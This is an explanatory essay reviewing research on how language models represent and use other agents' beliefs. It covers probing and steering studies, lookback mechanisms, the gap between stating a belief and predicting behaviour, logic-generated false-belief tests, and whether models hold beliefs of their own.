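Correct answers alone don't show whether a model represents a character's belief or has learned patterns that work for such stories. In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) examined Mistral-7B's internals to find out. In one of their stories, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in only one of the story's two versions. The researchers paired each story with a statement such as "The milk pitcher contains oat milk". For every attention head, they trained one probe to predict whether the statement was true in the story and another to predict whether Noor believed it.

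Many attention heads carried information about what was in the pitcher. For most heads, probes predicted Noor's belief no better than chance, but for a group in the middle layers, they predicted it with over 80% accuracy. So the model's activations distinguished what she believed from what was in the pitcher.

The researchers then steered the model along a direction for "Noor believes this, but it is false". Mistral's accuracy rose from 33% to 66% on false-belief questions but fell from 95% to 85% on true-belief questions. It got both versions of a story right 58% of the time, up from 31%. Steering along random directions changed almost nothing. In DeepSeek-7B, similar steering raised false-belief accuracy from 47% to 74%, but the share of stories with both versions right rose only from 37% to 38%, so steering seems to have replaced one bias with another. In *From Black Boxes to Transparent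 Minds*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) found heads that separate perspectives in models that also process video, and steering improved those models' answers as well.

### How a model looks a belief up

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, traced the process step by step, mainly in Llama-3-70B-Instruct. Their stories have two characters who cannot see each other. For example, Bob fills a bottle with beer, and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. The model has to say what Carla believes the cup contains. It appears to work as follows:

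1. It tags each character, object and drink as first or second in the story.
2. At the word "coffee", it stores the tags for Carla and the cup together with the tag "second drink".
3. When the question mentions Carla and the cup, it uses their tags to find "second drink".
4. It uses "second drink" to fetch the word "coffee".

To test this, the researchers ran a second story in which Carla and her cup came first and she poured tea. They copied the activations at the last token of that run into the original run. When they copied a layer after the 56th, the answer changed from "coffee" to "tea", so by then the model had already fetched the word. When they copied a layer between the 34th and the 52nd, the answer changed to "beer", which is the wrong answer in both stories. We would expect this if those layers contained only "first drink", which the model then looked up in the original story.

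The model uses another lookup to track what characters can see. If Bob can't see Carla, the model should answer "unknown" when asked what he believes is in her cup. The researchers took a story in which Bob can see Carla and copied the model's activations for the sentence that says so into its run on the story in which he can't. The model's answer changed from "unknown" to the drink Carla had poured.

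These interventions are much stronger evidence than a probe because they predict surprising answers, not just correct ones. But each experiment used 80 simple stories, and the model already answered the questions about all of them correctly. To answer these questions, the model may also need only tags for who poured what. The experiments don't show that it would use the same method for someone like Ben, whose true belief later became false.

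### Stating a belief and using it

An agent can know what another person believes and still fail to act on it. *SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) tests this with 1,147 two-sentence stories. In one, a can of Pringles contains mouldy chips, and Mary takes the can to the supermarket cashier. The model has to say whether Mary knows about the mould, whether she will pay for the can or report the mould, and whether paying was reasonable. Each question has two possible answers.

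Several leading models, including GPT-5, were right more than 95% of the time about what a character knew, but were at least 30 percentage points worse at predicting what the character would do. Of 21 models, only o1-preview scored above 80% on predicting behaviour, at 84.1%.

The gap between recognising what people know and predicting what they will do is clearest in small models. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, 2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B recognised what characters knew 99.4% of the time but predicted their behaviour correctly only 28.9% of the time. Guessing would have scored 50%, so the model usually predicted that characters would act on facts that only the reader had. Stories don't usually mention such facts unless they are going to matter, which may partly explain the error. But a reminder of the character's mental state raised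 the score to 63.2%, which suggests that the model often had the information it needed and didn't use it. Worked examples raised the behaviour score to 66.0% but lowered the model's score on whether the behaviour was reasonable from 26.2% to 14.0%.

*Position* (2024), by Matthew Riemer and colleagues, calls the two abilities literal and functional theory of mind, and argues that most tests measure only the literal kind. In simple games with simple partners, models could be good at either kind and poor at the other.

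*EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured both abilities in the same tasks. Two or more agents work in a simulated house. Each has private information, can enter only some rooms, and can send only a few messages. At the end, the researchers ask each agent what another agent knows. On the hard tasks, none of the seven models, including GPT-5.4 and a Gemini Pro model, completed any task in all three attempts, although they correctly answered 45% of the questions about what other agents knew.

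The gap is smaller than these figures suggest, because the first requires three successes in a row and the second is an average over single attempts. Models completed about 5% of the hard tasks on average in a single attempt. The researchers also generated the hard tasks mainly from examples that current models had failed. On the standard tasks, the gap disappeared or reversed for some models. Gemini Pro, for example, completed 39% of those tasks and answered 28% of the questions.

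The individual failures are more convincing, because 37 of the 40 that Juneja and colleagues examined came from problems with which agents knew what. The tasks were all ones that agents could complete when they shared all their information, so the agents were able to do the physical work. In one failure, an agent told its partners which cabinet to use after they had already put the object on the wrong one. In another, an agent opened a fridge but never told the teammates who needed to know. A coding agent makes the same mistake if it can tell us that Ben hasn't heard about the new retry limit but leaves the limit out of its note to him.

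Models also have this difficulty with their own beliefs. The models that Sobotka and colleagues studied stated their beliefs about an opponent but failed to choose the best reply to those beliefs. Okcu and colleagues found that when they transplanted a model's written reasoning from one decision to another, the model's action followed that reasoning. If a model's actions depend this heavily on what it has just written, it makes sense that a reminder about Mary would help.

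### Generating and checking the tests with logic

*MindGames* (2023) uses dynamic epistemic logic, which describes how events change what agents know and believe, to generate both the stories in its test problems and the correct answers. Some of the problems are puzzles about muddy foreheads. Suppose Alice and Bob can each see the other's forehead but not their own. Someone announces, "At least one of you is muddy," and Bob then says he doesn't know whether he is muddy. Alice can infer that she is muddy, because if her forehead were clean, Bob would know that his was muddy.

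| World | Alice | Bob | After the announcement | After Bob speaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Muddy | Muddy | Possible | Possible |
| 2 | Muddy | Clean | Possible | Possible |
| 3 | Clean | Muddy | Possible | Ruled out |
| 4 | Clean | Clean | Ruled out | Ruled out |

The announcement rules out World 4. In World 3, Bob would see that Alice was clean and conclude that he was muddy, so his answer that he doesn't know rules out World 3. Alice is muddy in both remaining worlds, so she now knows that she is muddy. Bob still can't tell World 1 from World 2.

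A false-belief story includes an event that somebody misses, unlike an announcement, which everyone hears. The logic represents this with arrows between events as well as between worlds. *DEL-ToM* (Wu, Xie et al., 2025) uses a story in which John puts chocolate in a drawer and leaves, and Mary then moves it to the table. The two events are "Mary moves the chocolate" and "nothing happens". Mary's arrow from the first event leads back to that event, but John's leads to "nothing happens" because he doesn't know that anything happened.

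The update pairs each old world with each event that could happen in it. An arrow joins two pairs if one arrow joins their worlds and another joins their events. In the actual pair, the chocolate is on the table, and Mary's arrow leads from this pair back to itself. John's arrow leads to the pair in which nothing happened, where the chocolate is still in the drawer. So John believes the chocolate is in the drawer, and Mary believes that he believes this.

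A program can repeat this calculation after every sentence of a story. Wu and colleagues generated 20,000 problems, had GPT-4o-mini reason through them step by step, and used the logic to mark each step right or wrong. They then trained a verifier, a version of Llama 3.1 8B, to predict the marks. To answer a new question, a small model writes up to 1,024 chains of reasoning, the verifier scores them, and the system picks the answer with the highest total score. On Hi-ToM, this raised the accuracy of Llama 3.2 3B from 47.4% to 81.0% and of Qwen3-4B from 75.1% to 84.5%. Taking the most common answer without the verifier did not help, so the gain did not come just from writing many chains.

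The verifier also improved most small models' performance on Kosinski's hand-written stories, which were not in its training data. But it is a neural network that imitates the logic, so it can accept an incorrect step. Few Hi-ToM questions require deeply nested beliefs, so success on Hi-ToM is little evidence that a model can track them.

You et al. used a program, instead of the language model, to reason about nested beliefs. The model reads a story once and records who saw each change and who knew that those people had seen it. The program then looks up the answers in these records. Four models averaged 70.3% with this method on chains of four people and 81.0% on chains of five, compared with 39.3% and 34.8% when they reasoned step by step in writing. When the researchers supplied correct records for a set of 90 questions, the program answered every question correctly.

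### From tracking a belief to having one

The best argument that a system that understands Sally's false belief must have beliefs itself starts from what the test requires. To recognise that Sally is wrong, a model has to represent the marble's real location, in the box, separately from where she thinks it is. Its representation of the real location looks like the model's own belief. Zhu and colleagues interpret their results this way, describing the information about what is true in the story as the model's belief. They also found single attention heads that carried both this information and the character's belief, which suggests that the model uses the same components for both. The errors about Mary also fit this argument. A model that predicts she will report the mould is relying on its own information about the can, as people do when they forget that others don't know what they know.

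One objection is that a model can track what is true in a story without believing it about the world. A novelist can keep track of what every character thinks, and of what really happened to the marble, without believing that there was a marble. The model may likewise be simulating an all-knowing narrator alongside the barista. The logic programs strengthen this objection because they keep facts and nested beliefs apart perfectly when they have correct records, yet few people would say that a short lookup program believes anything. Prakash and colleagues similarly warn against treating the mechanism they found as evidence of sentience.

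The objection succeeds against the general inference, because a system can be skilled at tracking beliefs without having any. But the comparison with a novelist is weaker for an agent at work, because the agent acts on what it represents as fact. Suppose the coding agent has to predict what retry limit Ben will write and also set the limit in its own code. If it predicts five for Ben and uses three itself, it is treating three as the correct limit. Researchers could then alter its representations of the two numbers separately. If changing the first altered only the prediction about Ben, and changing the second altered the agent's own code, the second would be functioning as a belief. The evidence would be how the agent used that representation, and its skill at predicting Ben would only have helped researchers find it.
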